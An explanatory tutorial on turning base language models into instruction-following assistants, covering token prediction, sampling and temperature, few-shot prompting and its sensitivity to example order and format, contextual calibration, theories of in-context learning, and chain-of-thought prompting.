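# From prompting and instruction fine-tuning to reinforcement learning from human feedback

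## From predicting text to following instructions

A large language model is a computer program that calculates how probable each possible next piece of a text is. Developers make one by *pretraining*: they run the program over an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the web, and adjust it until its predictions fit the text. The result is a *base model*, which can fluently continue a recipe, a legal contract or an argument on an internet forum, but does not reliably do what someone asks. People use several methods to turn a base model into a chatbot such as ChatGPT. They write better prompts, train the model further on instructions paired with good answers (*instruction fine-tuning*), and train it on human judgements of which answers are better (*reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF). *Post-training* is the general name for training done after pretraining to make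 a model useful and well behaved.

### How a base model produces text

The pieces of text are called *tokens*, and they may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. A typical vocabulary has 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers who use these systems. Dividing text this way affects how models behave. Until recently, for example, they would confidently miscount the r's in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few numbered chunks rather than as individual letters.

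A language model uses a very long list of numbers, called its *parameters* (or weights), to turn incoming tokens into predictions. Pretraining sets the values of these parameters, and a model's size usually means how many it has. OpenAI's first GPT had 117 million parameters in 2018, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, according to Jesse Mu's slides from a 2023 Stanford lecture, *Prompting, Instruction Finetuning, and RLHF*.

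A language model's output is a probability distribution over the next token. *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives the example of "So long and thanks for", where the next token is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. The example keeps only four tokens, whereas a real model spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary. In symbols, the model computes $P(w_i \mid w_{<i})$, the probability of the token at position $i$ given all the tokens before it. To write text, the program draws one token from the distribution (*sampling*), appends it, and computes a new distribution for the longer text. If the first draw gives "all", the second may well give "the". The loop continues until the program draws a token that marks the end or reaches a length limit.

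Because the draw is random, the same input can yield different outputs. Whoever runs the model can adjust this randomness with a setting called the *temperature*, τ, which raises each probability to the power 1/τ and then rescales the results to sum to 1. At τ = 0.5 the four numbers above become roughly 0.58, 0.33, 0.07 and 0.02, and at τ = 2 they become 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15. Low temperatures therefore give predictable text, while high ones give varied text that more often stops making sense. Temperature offers only crude control, because it cannot change which token ranks first.

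In pretraining, the developers already have the true next token, since a person wrote it. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. If the real text continued with "all", the penalty is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82; if it continued with "that", the penalty is about 2.53. Each training step adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and a modern run covers trillions of tokens. The method scales in large part because nobody has to label anything. But the penalty depends only on how well the model predicted the next token, not on whether a continuation is true or useful to the user.

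A model still acquires a good deal of knowledge by learning to predict text. Jurafsky and Martin point out that to predict the last word of "The square root of 4 is 2", a model has to pick up a bit of arithmetic. But it learns what texts are likely to contain, which isn't always true. Mu's 2023 lecture, *Prompting, Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a test in which a character named Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. If the text introduces Pat as a physicist, the model's continuation has Pat predict that the two will land together. If the text mentions that Pat has never seen the demonstration, Pat predicts that the ball will land first. The second continuation is wrong about the physics but plausible for Pat, and a good predictor of human writing needs to be able to produce both.

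### Predicting text is not the same as helping

OpenAI's announcement *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) includes an example in which GPT-3, the base model that OpenAI then sold through its programming interface (API), was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. Instead of an explanation, GPT-3 produced four more requests, which were to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old.

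The output is a sensible continuation of the prompt. Mu guesses that a line like this, found on the internet, might belong to a list of things to do with a six-year-old, so the next line would be another item. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) reprint a second failure with the same cause in an earlier draft of their textbook. The prompt asks for a French translation of "The small dog", but the model writes an English sentence in which the small dog crosses the road.

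These are single samples that people picked because they illustrate the point well, so they do not show how often the model fails. Another sample might have produced a decent account of the moon landing. But the mismatch does not depend on the failure rate. Pretraining favours whatever is likely to come next, and how likely an answer is to follow a question depends on the kind of document where such a question usually appears. Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI at the time, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that predicting the next word is "very different than safely and effectively doing a task the user wants to perform".

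*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, begins by observing that making language models bigger does not inherently make them better at following a user's intent. More recent models can still have this problem. Barolo compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of a recent three-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral. The base version continued the text of the instruction, while the tuned version responded to it.

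A base model can still help a user. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a prompt that consists of "Q:", a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, and then "A:". We would expect "Charles" to be a probable next token, and "Darwin" to be the most probable one after it. The user gets an answer because this layout, which the moon-landing prompt lacked, makes an answer the likely continuation.

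### Where each method acts

There are two places to intervene: the text that goes into the model, and the parameters.

A *prompt* is the text that a model continues, and its writer chooses the words to make the desired continuation likely. The writer may include *prompt examples*, which are solved cases of the task, so that the continuation follows their pattern. They may also get the model to write out intermediate reasoning before its answer, a *chain of thought*, either by showing such reasoning in the examples or by asking for it. None of these techniques changes the model's parameters. When a model does a new task from instructions or examples in the prompt, researchers call it *in-context learning*, and Jurafsky and Martin stress that only the context and the activations (the intermediate numbers that the network computes from the context) change.

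Instruction fine-tuning changes the model's parameters. Developers collect instructions paired with good answers and continue training the model on them, using the same next-token loss as in pretraining. After training on enough pairs, the model is likely to follow a request with an answer, even without the labels "Q:" and "A:".

RLHF also changes the parameters, but it starts from people's comparisons of the model's answers. A second model learns to predict which answers people prefer and uses those predictions to score new ones. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

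Anyone with access to a chatbot can write a prompt, but changing the model's parameters requires access to them, training data and computing power. The change also affects everyone who uses that copy of the model, including people who would have preferred the old behaviour.

### Four questions about control

It is tempting to rank these methods by how much control they give, but "control" covers several things that need not go together. *Controllability* will mean how far, how reliably and how lastingly someone can direct a model's output, and whose direction prevails. That comes to four questions:

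1. What can someone specify? A prompt can easily state a topic, an audience and a length. "Simple without being condescending" is harder to pin down in words, and a person may find it easier to say which of two answers has the quality than to write a rule for it.
2. How often does the output comply? Sampling makes this a rate. One good answer to the moon-landing request is weak evidence; ninety-five out of a hundred would be much better.
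3. How long does the effect last? An instruction in a prompt can work only while it is part of the text from which the model continues. A change to the parameters carries over from one conversation to the next, until someone trains the model again.
4. Whose instruction wins? Companies that deploy a chatbot usually place a *system prompt* before each conversation. Jurafsky and Martin's example tells the model to be a helpful and knowledgeable assistant and to answer concisely. If the user then asks for a rambling ten-page answer, the two instructions conflict. The developer has had a say too, through the training. Pretraining by itself sets no order of rank among these people: for a base model, the company's words and the user's words form one string of text.

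The same change in a model can improve its result on one question and worsen it on another. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that models which follow instructions more readily may also be easier to misuse, because some users will ask for unsafe output. Complying more often counts in a model's favour on the second question, but whether it is welcome depends on the fourth. OpenAI concluded that models need to refuse certain instructions.

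### The order of the methods and the order of the dates

The view that each of these methods makes up for failings of the one before comes from CS224N, Stanford's course on natural language processing. In the 2023 lecture Mu, then a PhD student there, introduced them as "increasingly complex ways of steering" a language model towards something like ChatGPT. He began with prompting, which needs no training but has limited room for examples and struggles with complex tasks. Next came instruction fine-tuning, which is straightforward and carries over to tasks outside the training data, but good answers are expensive to collect, and the training penalises every wrong token alike, however harmful the mistake. He ended with RLHF, which aims directly at human preferences. Mu's slides also list its drawbacks: reinforcement learning is tricky to get right, human preferences are fallible, and models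 of those preferences are even more fallible.

Going from prompting to instruction fine-tuning to RLHF is a good order for teaching the subject, but it isn't the historical order, because learning from preferences came first. Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues published *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* in 2017, the year before the first GPT. In their experiments with video games and simulated robots, a person watched two short clips of behaviour and chose the better one. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to language models in 2019, for continuing and summarising text. GPT-3, whose results made examples in prompts famous, followed in 2020. In 2021, Google researchers fine-tuned FLAN on many tasks phrased as instructions. Chain-of-thought prompting and the paper on InstructGPT (GPT-3 after instruction fine-tuning and RLHF) both came out in 2022.

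In its January 2022 announcement of InstructGPT, OpenAI described RLHF as an existing technique and mentioned that an earlier version of the InstructGPT models had been in use on its API since January 2021, before FLAN appeared. Some parts of the technique are much older than language models of this kind. According to Mu's slides, the statistical model behind the comparisons comes from Bradley and Terry in 1952, and a basic method for the reinforcement learning step comes from Williams in 1992.

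The lecture combines two ways of ordering the methods. The step from prompting to fine-tuning follows the effort required, since trying out a prompt takes minutes, while fine-tuning takes a dataset and a training run. The step from instruction fine-tuning to RLHF follows the pipeline OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, which started with written answers, went on to comparisons and finished with reinforcement learning. That sequence is not fixed, as Mu's slides start RLHF from a pretrained model that is "possibly" instruction-finetuned. RLHF also takes the most effort only when the whole process is counted. A single comparison can easily take less effort than a single written answer since, as Jurafsky and Martin note, people can have an opinion about a result without knowing how to produce it.

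With a finished chatbot, prompting comes after the developer has done all the training. Yang's *Post-training*, the 2026 version of the Stanford lecture, has no section on prompting. It opens with instruction fine-tuning and spends a good part of its time on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It still makes sense for someone who has only a base model to follow Mu's order and start with prompting, because trying a prompt takes almost no effort.

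## Writing a prompt and choosing examples for it

A base model has no "classify" setting, so a user who wants it to label film reviews as positive or negative has to write a text that the correct label would naturally complete.

### Building a prompt step by step

An early example with OpenAI's GPT-2 showed how short an instruction can be. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford et al. (2019) got the model to summarise news articles by adding "TL;DR:" after each one. The abbreviation stands for "too long; didn't read", and people on internet forums write it before a short version of a long post, so a summary is a likely continuation. Without this hint, GPT-2's scores fell by 6.4 points on average. Even with it, the summaries were poor and barely beat three sentences taken from the article at random.

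For film reviews, the equivalent is to write "Review:", then the review, then "Sentiment:" on a new line. An instruction at the top says what the task is, and a few prompt examples show it:

```
Decide whether each film review is positive or negative.

Review: The jokes were stale by the second act.
Sentiment: Negative

Review: A warm, funny film with a terrific lead.
Sentiment: Positive

Review: I checked my watch four times.
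Sentiment:
```

Every example follows the same template, and the last label stays blank for the model to fill in. Researchers call a prompt *zero-shot* if it has no examples, *one-shot* if it has one and *few-shot* if it has several. The writer has to decide which examples to include, how many, in what order and in what format, down to the punctuation. A sensible starting point is to choose examples that resemble the real inputs, show each label about equally often, and mix the labels rather than putting all the negative ones last.

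There are two ways to get a label from the model. One is to let it generate text and have a program search that text for a label, which fails if the model writes "Mixed" or starts a paragraph of criticism. The other is to compare the probabilities of "Positive" and "Negative" as the next token and choose the more likely one. This always returns a valid label, but it needs access to the probabilities, which many chatbots don't give.

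The last step is to test the prompt on labelled reviews that don't appear in it. With 50 test reviews and an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way; with 250 it is about 5. Anyone who tries many prompts and keeps the best should then measure its accuracy on new labelled reviews, since part of its lead over the others will be luck.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested how well this kind of search works for ordering the examples. On classification tasks, trying 16 to 32 random orders was enough to reach over 98% of the accuracy of the best order they knew of, and using more than about 250 test cases brought little further benefit. However, the best order for one set of maths problems did no better than a random order on another set. The search also needs far more labelled cases than the few in the prompt, so the term "few-shot" understates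 how much data is used.

### What examples add

Before GPT-3, researchers usually fine-tuned a language model on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples to make it do a task well. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested how well GPT-3 could do tasks with no change to its parameters. They gave it an instruction alone, an instruction with one example, or as many examples as fitted into its *context window*, the most text a model can take in at once. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, usually enough for 10 to 100 examples.

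GPT-3 answered trivia questions from TriviaQA, without looking anything up, with an accuracy of 64.3% when given no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The last figure was the best known result among models that couldn't look anything up, including fine-tuned ones. On CoQA, which consists of conversational questions about a passage, GPT-3 scored 81.5, 84.0 and 85.0 out of 100 in the same three settings, measured by word overlap with the correct answer. On both tests, GPT-3 achieved most of its performance without examples, and the first example improved the score more than all the later ones combined.

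The gap between zero-shot and few-shot results often grew with model size. Brown and colleagues took this as a sign that larger models make better use of examples. Even with examples, GPT-3 did poorly on ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, and on some reading comprehension tasks.

Some models now have context windows of a million tokens or more, which leaves room for *many-shot* prompting. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues at Google DeepMind put hundreds or thousands of examples into prompts for Gemini 1.5 Pro and saw gains in translation, summarisation, planning and mathematics. Where good worked solutions were scarce, they had the model write solutions and used those that reached the right final answer as examples. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports similar gains on tasks with images.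 On 9 of 10 datasets, Gemini's performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of examples, so going from 10 examples to 100 helped about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

How much additional examples help depends on the task. In *Can Long-Context Language Models Subsume Retrieval, RAG, SQL, and More?* (2024), Gemini kept improving with more examples on a dialogue classification task and on questions about dates, but not on a puzzle that requires keeping track of swapped objects. An example can show what kind of answer to give without making a hard computation easier. Even worked solutions may add little for recent strong models. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) concludes that they mainly bring the output into the expected format, and that prompts without them usually do as well or better.

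### Sensitivity to order, labels and format

The order of the examples in the film-review prompt wouldn't matter to a person, but it can greatly change a model's accuracy. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters two labelled film reviews, the negative one first, and it classified 88.5% of the test reviews correctly. When they put the positive one first, accuracy dropped to 51.3%, close to chance. With four examples, accuracy ranged from 54.3% to 93.4% depending only on their order.

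They traced much of the instability to three biases. GPT-3 favoured labels that were frequent in the prompt, labels near the end of the prompt, and words common in pretraining text. The bias towards later labels could outweigh the bias towards frequent ones. After three positive examples followed by one negative, the model labelled nearly 90% of reviews negative. The bias towards common words appeared on a test with equal numbers of items in 14 categories, where the model answered "book" eleven times as often as "artist". One example can therefore be worse than none. On that same test, accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one, because the model frequently repeated the label it had just seen.

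In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tried all 24 orders of four examples on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of several sizes. Scores on film reviews ranged from around 50% to over 85%, and good orders had nothing obvious in common. One order scored 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% with the next size down. The orders' scores on the 2.7-billion and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 had a correlation of only 0.05, so someone who tunes a prompt on a small model to save money may learn nothing about the large one.

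With most of the bad orders, the model gave nearly every input the same label. Lu and colleagues used this to choose an order without labelled test cases. They had the model generate new inputs in the style of the examples, classified those inputs under each candidate order, and kept the orders whose predicted labels were most evenly spread. This gave an average relative improvement of 13%. The method should work less well when one label is much more common than the others, as in detecting rare fraud, because an even spread of predictions is then a sign of error.

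A prompt's format also affects how well a model performs. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) wrote rules that generate equivalent layouts of the same prompt, differing in capital letters, spacing, separators and the numbering of options. They kept the examples and their order fixed. Across 53 tasks, with ten layouts for each, the median performance gap between the best and worst layout was 7.5 percentage points. The largest gap they found was 76 points, with Meta's LLaMA-2-13B. Gaps remained with larger models, more examples and instruction fine-tuning.

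Some of these gaps are large enough to change which model looks better. Sclar and colleagues compared the 13-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2. When one version led by at least two points in one layout, the other led by at least two points in another layout 14% of the time.

Prompt wording still affects how well a model performs after post-training. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), a review, cites a gap of 45.48 points between the best and worst prompts for the chat version of LLaMA-2-70B. It also cites evidence that instruction-tuned models do worse when an instruction is phrased in a valid way that was absent from their training.

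### How much of this is bad marking?

More recent tests still find that small formatting choices can change scores a lot. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the character that separates the examples, trying 30 characters on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. The gap between the best and worst separators was 18.3 points for a Llama model, 23.5 for Qwen and 29.4 for Gemma. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 78.59% with "@" between the examples and 32.97% with a question mark, but the lower score is an outlier, over four standard deviations below the model's average of 69.30% across all the separators (the standard deviation was 8.80). Stating in the prompt which separator it used raised Qwen's score by 14.2 points.

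The typical effect of example order is milder than the extreme cases suggest. Li and colleagues compared reordering the same examples with replacing them, on models from 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and on GPT-5-nano, the smallest GPT-5, but not on the largest commercial models. Accuracy varied with a standard deviation of about 2.0 points when they reordered the examples and about 2.3 when they replaced them. Order still deserves nearly as much attention as the choice of examples, but in most cases it will not make the difference between success and chance-level accuracy.

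A low score may not mean that the model's answers were wrong. Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, put the same questions to four models in five formats. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the average gap in accuracy between the best and worst format was 76 percentage points, compared with 2 for the much larger Qwen-2.5-72B. One of the formats required JSON, a notation that other programs can read, and forbade any additional markup. Phi-4 added markup to 85.3% of its answers anyway, and the marking program could read only 2.8% of them. Mehta also cut off every answer at 24 tokens, which is very little for a format that requires reasoning before the answer. These results therefore reflect whether a model sticks to a format much more than whether it can work out the answer, though a company whose software has to read the output still can't use a right answer that is unreadable.

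Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from how answers are marked. They posed questions to seven models in twelve wordings and marked the answers twice, once with the usual mechanical rules and once with another language model that judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. For Google's Gemma-2 on a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across wordings was 0.28 with the mechanical rules and 0.005 with the judging model. Human markers largely agreed with the judging model.

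However, the human marking also shows that wording can affect individual answers. Across six sets of questions, 27% of the questions were answered correctly with some of the twelve wordings and incorrectly with others. On a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 48%. Average accuracy can still hold steady because the gains and losses cancel out. A steady average is good enough for comparing models, but someone who asks a question once may get a wrong answer that a different wording would have avoided.

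Zhao and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two labels, so unreadable answers can't explain the early results on film reviews. But they found a different flaw in the marking, which was the usual rule of answering "Positive" whenever its probability exceeds 50%. With one of their prompts, this rule produced many errors because GPT-3 gave "Positive" too high a probability for reviews in general, though it still ranked good ones above bad ones. With the cut-off at 68%, the same model and prompt were right 94% of the time.

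### Correcting the bias with an empty input

That cut-off came from labelled data. *Contextual calibration*, which Zhao and colleagues proposed, estimates the bias without labels by running the prompt with the review left blank. A blank review gives no evidence for either label, so any preference for one must come from the prompt or from pretraining.

Write $p_k$ for the probability of label $k$ on the real input and $c_k$ for its probability on the empty one. The corrected probability is

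$$q_k = \frac{p_k / c_k}{\sum_j p_j / c_j}.$$

Suppose a model gives a review probabilities of 0.6 for "Positive" and 0.4 for "Negative", so it answers "Positive". With the same prompt and an empty input, it gives 0.7 and 0.3. Dividing the review's probabilities by these gives 0.6/0.7 ≈ 0.86 and 0.4/0.3 ≈ 1.33, and dividing each result by their total, about 2.19, gives about 0.39 and 0.61. The answer changes to "Negative" because the review lowered the probability of "Positive" from 0.7 to 0.6. With two labels, the method is equivalent to moving the cut-off for "Positive" from 50% to its probability on the empty input, here 70%.

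Zhao and colleagues averaged the model's predictions over three inputs without content, one of which was the string "N/A". With four examples, the correction raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy at sorting news stories by topic from 61.0% to 85.9%. With one example, its accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another barely changed, going from 62.9% to 62.8%.

The correction assumes that an unbiased model would favor no label when the input is uninformative. If 90% of the reviews really are positive, a starting preference for "Positive" is reasonable, and removing it can do harm. "N/A" may also be a poor stand-in for an uninformative review. According to the survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), later methods use random words from the task's own texts instead, or estimate the bias for each label in other ways, though the random-word methods can still fail when an input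 consists of several sentences. Lu and colleagues found that calibration raised accuracy a lot, but that accuracy still varied widely with the order of the examples.

### What a model takes from the examples

Sewon Min and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested whether the examples teach the model which inputs go with which labels. They replaced the labels with random ones from the same set, so that the review about stale jokes might be labeled "Positive". Across a range of models up to GPT-3, accuracy generally fell by no more than 5 percentage points. It fell more when they replaced the inputs with unrelated sentences, or the labels with random English words. They concluded that the examples mostly show the model which labels are possible, what the inputs look like and how the text is laid out. From pretraining, the model can already connect "stale" with "Negative".

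Random labels, however, follow no rule that a model could learn. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed every label, marking good reviews "Negative" and bad ones "Positive". Small models still gave the ordinary labels, but the largest followed the examples, so their accuracy against the true labels fell well below chance. Larger models were also better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". Instruction fine-tuning made models less likely to follow reversed labels, so it strengthened their reliance on the words' usual meanings.

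The two findings are compatible. A prompt can identify a task the model has already learned, in which case the labels hardly matter as long as they look familiar. A sufficiently capable model can also learn a new rule from the examples if they are consistent, and more examples help it do so. In the many-shot experiments, Agarwal and colleagues altered the sentiment labels, and with enough examples Gemini's accuracy on the new labels approached its accuracy on the normal ones.

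### How in-context learning might work

A good explanation has to account for why random labels do little harm on familiar tasks, why large models follow consistently reversed labels, and why the order of the examples matters. Most explanations refer to *attention*, the part of a language model that moves information between positions in the text. At each position the model holds a list of numbers, its activations. An *attention head* compares the current position with earlier ones, weights each by how well it matches, and brings in information from them in proportion to those weights. A model has many heads in each of its successive layers.

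**Copying by induction heads.** *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) describes a two-step mechanism for copying from earlier text. Suppose a text contains the invented name "Zorbel Quist" and "Zorbel" later appears again. When the model processes "Quist", a head in one layer adds the information that the preceding token was "Zorbel". At the second "Zorbel", a head in a later layer, called the *induction head*, uses that information to attend to "Quist" and raises the probability that "Quist" comes next.

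Olsson and colleagues observed that in small models, these heads form during a short period of training, and the ability to use earlier text improves sharply in the same period. Disabling the heads in these models removed much of that ability. For large models, their evidence was mostly correlational. They measured how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than early ones, which is a broader ability than few-shot learning.

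Copying explains why a model keeps to the prompt's layout and repeats its labels, but by itself it can't label a new review. Olsson and colleagues found heads that match similar rather than identical text, and such a head could copy the label of the most similar example. That fits the results with reversed labels well. But if the model only copied labels this way, random labels should be disastrous, and they aren't, so it must also draw on what it learned in pretraining.

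**Working out which task it is.** Sang Michael Xie and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that a document usually sticks to one topic and one style. To predict the next token, a model has to infer these hidden properties, which they call a *concept*. In a prompt, the concept is the task. The prediction is then an average over possible concepts, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

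$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept}).$$

An invented example shows how this can fit both findings about labels. Suppose there are only two concepts, ordinary sentiment labels and reversed ones, and pretraining makes the ordinary concept 10,000 times as probable. Because labels are sometimes wrong, let each reversed label multiply the odds in favour of the reversed concept by only 4, and each ordinary label divide them by 4. Seven reversed examples multiply the odds by 4⁷ = 16,384, which makes the reversed concept more probable. With sixteen random labels, about half are reversed and the factors mostly cancel. The reversed concept becomes more probable only if at least twelve of the sixteen are reversed, which happens less than 4% of the time. A small model that never follows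 reversed labels may assign the reversed concept far lower odds, or may not represent it at all.

The effect of example order is harder to explain. If the examples are independent pieces of evidence, multiplying their factors in a different order gives the same result. Xie and colleagues saw order effects in small models they trained on artificial text, but this falls far short of explaining why one order works for the largest GPT-2 model and fails for the next largest.

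**Attention as a training step.** Johannes von Oswald and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, showed that attention can carry out a miniature version of training on the examples. *Gradient descent* is the usual way to train a model: calculate in which direction the parameters should change to reduce the error, and take a step that way. Suppose that the examples are pairs of numbers $(x_i, y_i)$ and the task is to find a $w$ such that $y = wx$. Starting from $w = 0$, one step of size $\eta$ over $N$ examples gives this prediction for a new $x$:

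$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i \, (x_i x).$$

With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new input of 3 and η = 0.4, the prediction is 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6, which is correct. The formula has the same form as a simplified kind of attention, in which each earlier example contributes its $y_i$, weighted by how well its $x_i$ matches the new $x$. A layer of attention can therefore make this prediction without changing the model's parameters. When von Oswald and colleagues trained small models of this kind on such problems, the models learned to compute something very close to this formula.

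This shows that attention can learn a new rule from examples, which is what large models seem to do with reversed labels. It is weaker evidence about what happens in a model trained on ordinary text. A learner starting from nothing would learn nothing useful from random labels, whereas they hardly reduced GPT-3's accuracy. The sum in the formula is also the same whatever the order of the examples, which doesn't fit the film-review results.

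Roee Hendel and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, looked for a compact representation of the task that a model forms from the examples in its prompt. They used prompts such as "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo", ending with another country and an arrow. They recorded the activations at the last arrow in a middle layer, then inserted them at the arrow in a prompt with no examples, such as "Peru →". The model named the capital. Over a range of simple tasks, this method kept about 80–90% of the accuracy of an ordinary few-shot prompt. When they inserted activations from one task into a prompt with examples of another, the model mostly performed the task the activations came from.

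Eric Todd and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found similar representations in the combined output of a small number of attention heads. To identify these heads, they shuffled the answers among the examples in a prompt, replaced each head's output with its output from an intact prompt, and checked which replacements restored the right answer. Shuffling substantially hurt performance here, because only the pairing in a list of opposites shows what the task is. It did not in the experiments by Min and colleagues, where labels such as "Positive" and "Negative" indicate the task even when they are attached to the wrong reviews.

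These experiments intervene directly in the model, which makes them stronger evidence than a resemblance between two formulas. But they show only where a task representation ends up, not how the model derives it. The model might infer a familiar task, do something like gradient descent, or use different methods for different tasks. The experiments also used short answers, often a single word, and one vector may not be enough for a prompt with a thousand examples of a complicated rule. None of the four explanations, at least in its simple form, accounts for the erratic effects of example order.

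### How much control a prompt gives

A prompt can specify anything that its writer can describe or illustrate in the space available. It can even supply the dialogue layout that makes a base model act like an assistant. The context window limits a prompt's length, but models start to miss instructions before a prompt fills it. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with 10 to 160 simultaneous rules about such things as length and required words. By 80 rules, no model produced a single response that followed all of them. A model can follow most of the rules and still fail this test, since one that followed each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, would satisfy all 80 in fewer than 2% of its responses.

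The same preprint measured how well models find facts in long prompts. Accuracy stayed near its maximum up to roughly 64,000 to 128,000 tokens and then fell sharply, even in models with a larger advertised context window. Near their limits, the models mostly refused to answer rather than making something up. No layout was best in every case. Moving the rules between the system prompt and the user's message affected four of the five models, helping two and hurting two. So the second question, how often the output complies, has no general answer even for current models, and anyone who depends on a prompt has to test it on the model they intend to use, and again when the model changes.

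A prompt affects only the call it is sent with, so every call has to include the examples again. Twenty examples of 60 tokens each add 1,200 tokens per call, or 1.2 billion over a million calls. Providers may charge less for repeated text, but it still takes up room in the context window. The writer can, however, change the model's behaviour immediately by editing the prompt.

Text near the end of a base model's prompt can outweigh what came before, whoever wrote it. In the film-review prompt, a stranger's review comes just before "Sentiment:", and it is the only part the prompt writer didn't choose. If the review contains a few made-up examples with reversed labels, they are closer to the blank than the genuine examples and can outweigh them.

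## Asking the model to reason step by step

The film-review prompt has the model give a label as its next token. This is fine for a judgement most readers make at a glance, but few people could split a restaurant bill with a discount and a tip that quickly. Such problems call for a chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The three standard techniques for using one all date from 2022.

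### Worked examples, or just a sentence

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added the working to each example in a few-shot prompt. One example asks how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys 2 cans of 3. An ordinary prompt would give only the answer, 11. Theirs first states that 2 cans of 3 make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11. They then asked the model how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model wrongly answered 27 after the ordinary example, but after the worked one it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

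They wrote eight such examples and tried them on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. Google's PaLM, a base model with 540 billion parameters, solved 17.9% of the problems with ordinary examples and 56.9% with worked ones. Other researchers had fine-tuned GPT-3 on thousands of these problems, and it solved about a third, or 55% when a second trained model checked its answers.

Only models with around 100 billion parameters or more benefited from reasoning step by step. Smaller models wrote fluent steps that made no sense, and they did worse than when they answered directly. Wei and colleagues also read 50 solutions with correct answers from LaMDA, another Google model, and found sound reasoning in 48. Of 50 solutions with wrong answers, 23 were nearly right, with a small error such as a miscalculation or a missing step.

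Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, prompted models to reason without worked examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model write its reasoning. Then they sent the whole text back with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" to get an answer a program could read. With a version of InstructGPT, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic problems. Prompts with eight worked examples still did better, at 48.7% and 93.0%. "Let's think step by step" also worked on a base model, raising PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K from 12.5% to 43.0%.

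Some of their other gains are less impressive than they look. On a task that asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it, accuracy rose from 12.8% to 91.4%. But guessing would give about 50%, and the model scored 53.8% without any reasoning when the request for the answer was worded differently. The 12.8% was probably due to answers in the wrong form. Changing the wording made little difference on the two sets of maths problems.

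### Why writing the steps helps

A language model passes each position of the text through the same fixed number of layers. A layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, so the number of layers limits how many operations the model can do one after another before it produces a token. Written steps get around this limit because the model uses each token it writes as input when computing the next one. To answer the apple question directly, the model has to subtract and add in a single pass. Once "23 − 20 = 3" is in the text, it only has to add 6 to a number it can read.

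Wei and colleagues tested two other explanations. If the benefit came simply from the extra computation that more tokens allow, a row of dots before the answer should also help. If it came from helping the model recall relevant knowledge, the reasoning should also help when it follows the answer. Neither variant did noticeably better than ordinary prompting. That makes sense, because the dots are the same whatever the model has computed so far, so they can't pass on an intermediate result, and reasoning that follows the answer comes too late to change it.

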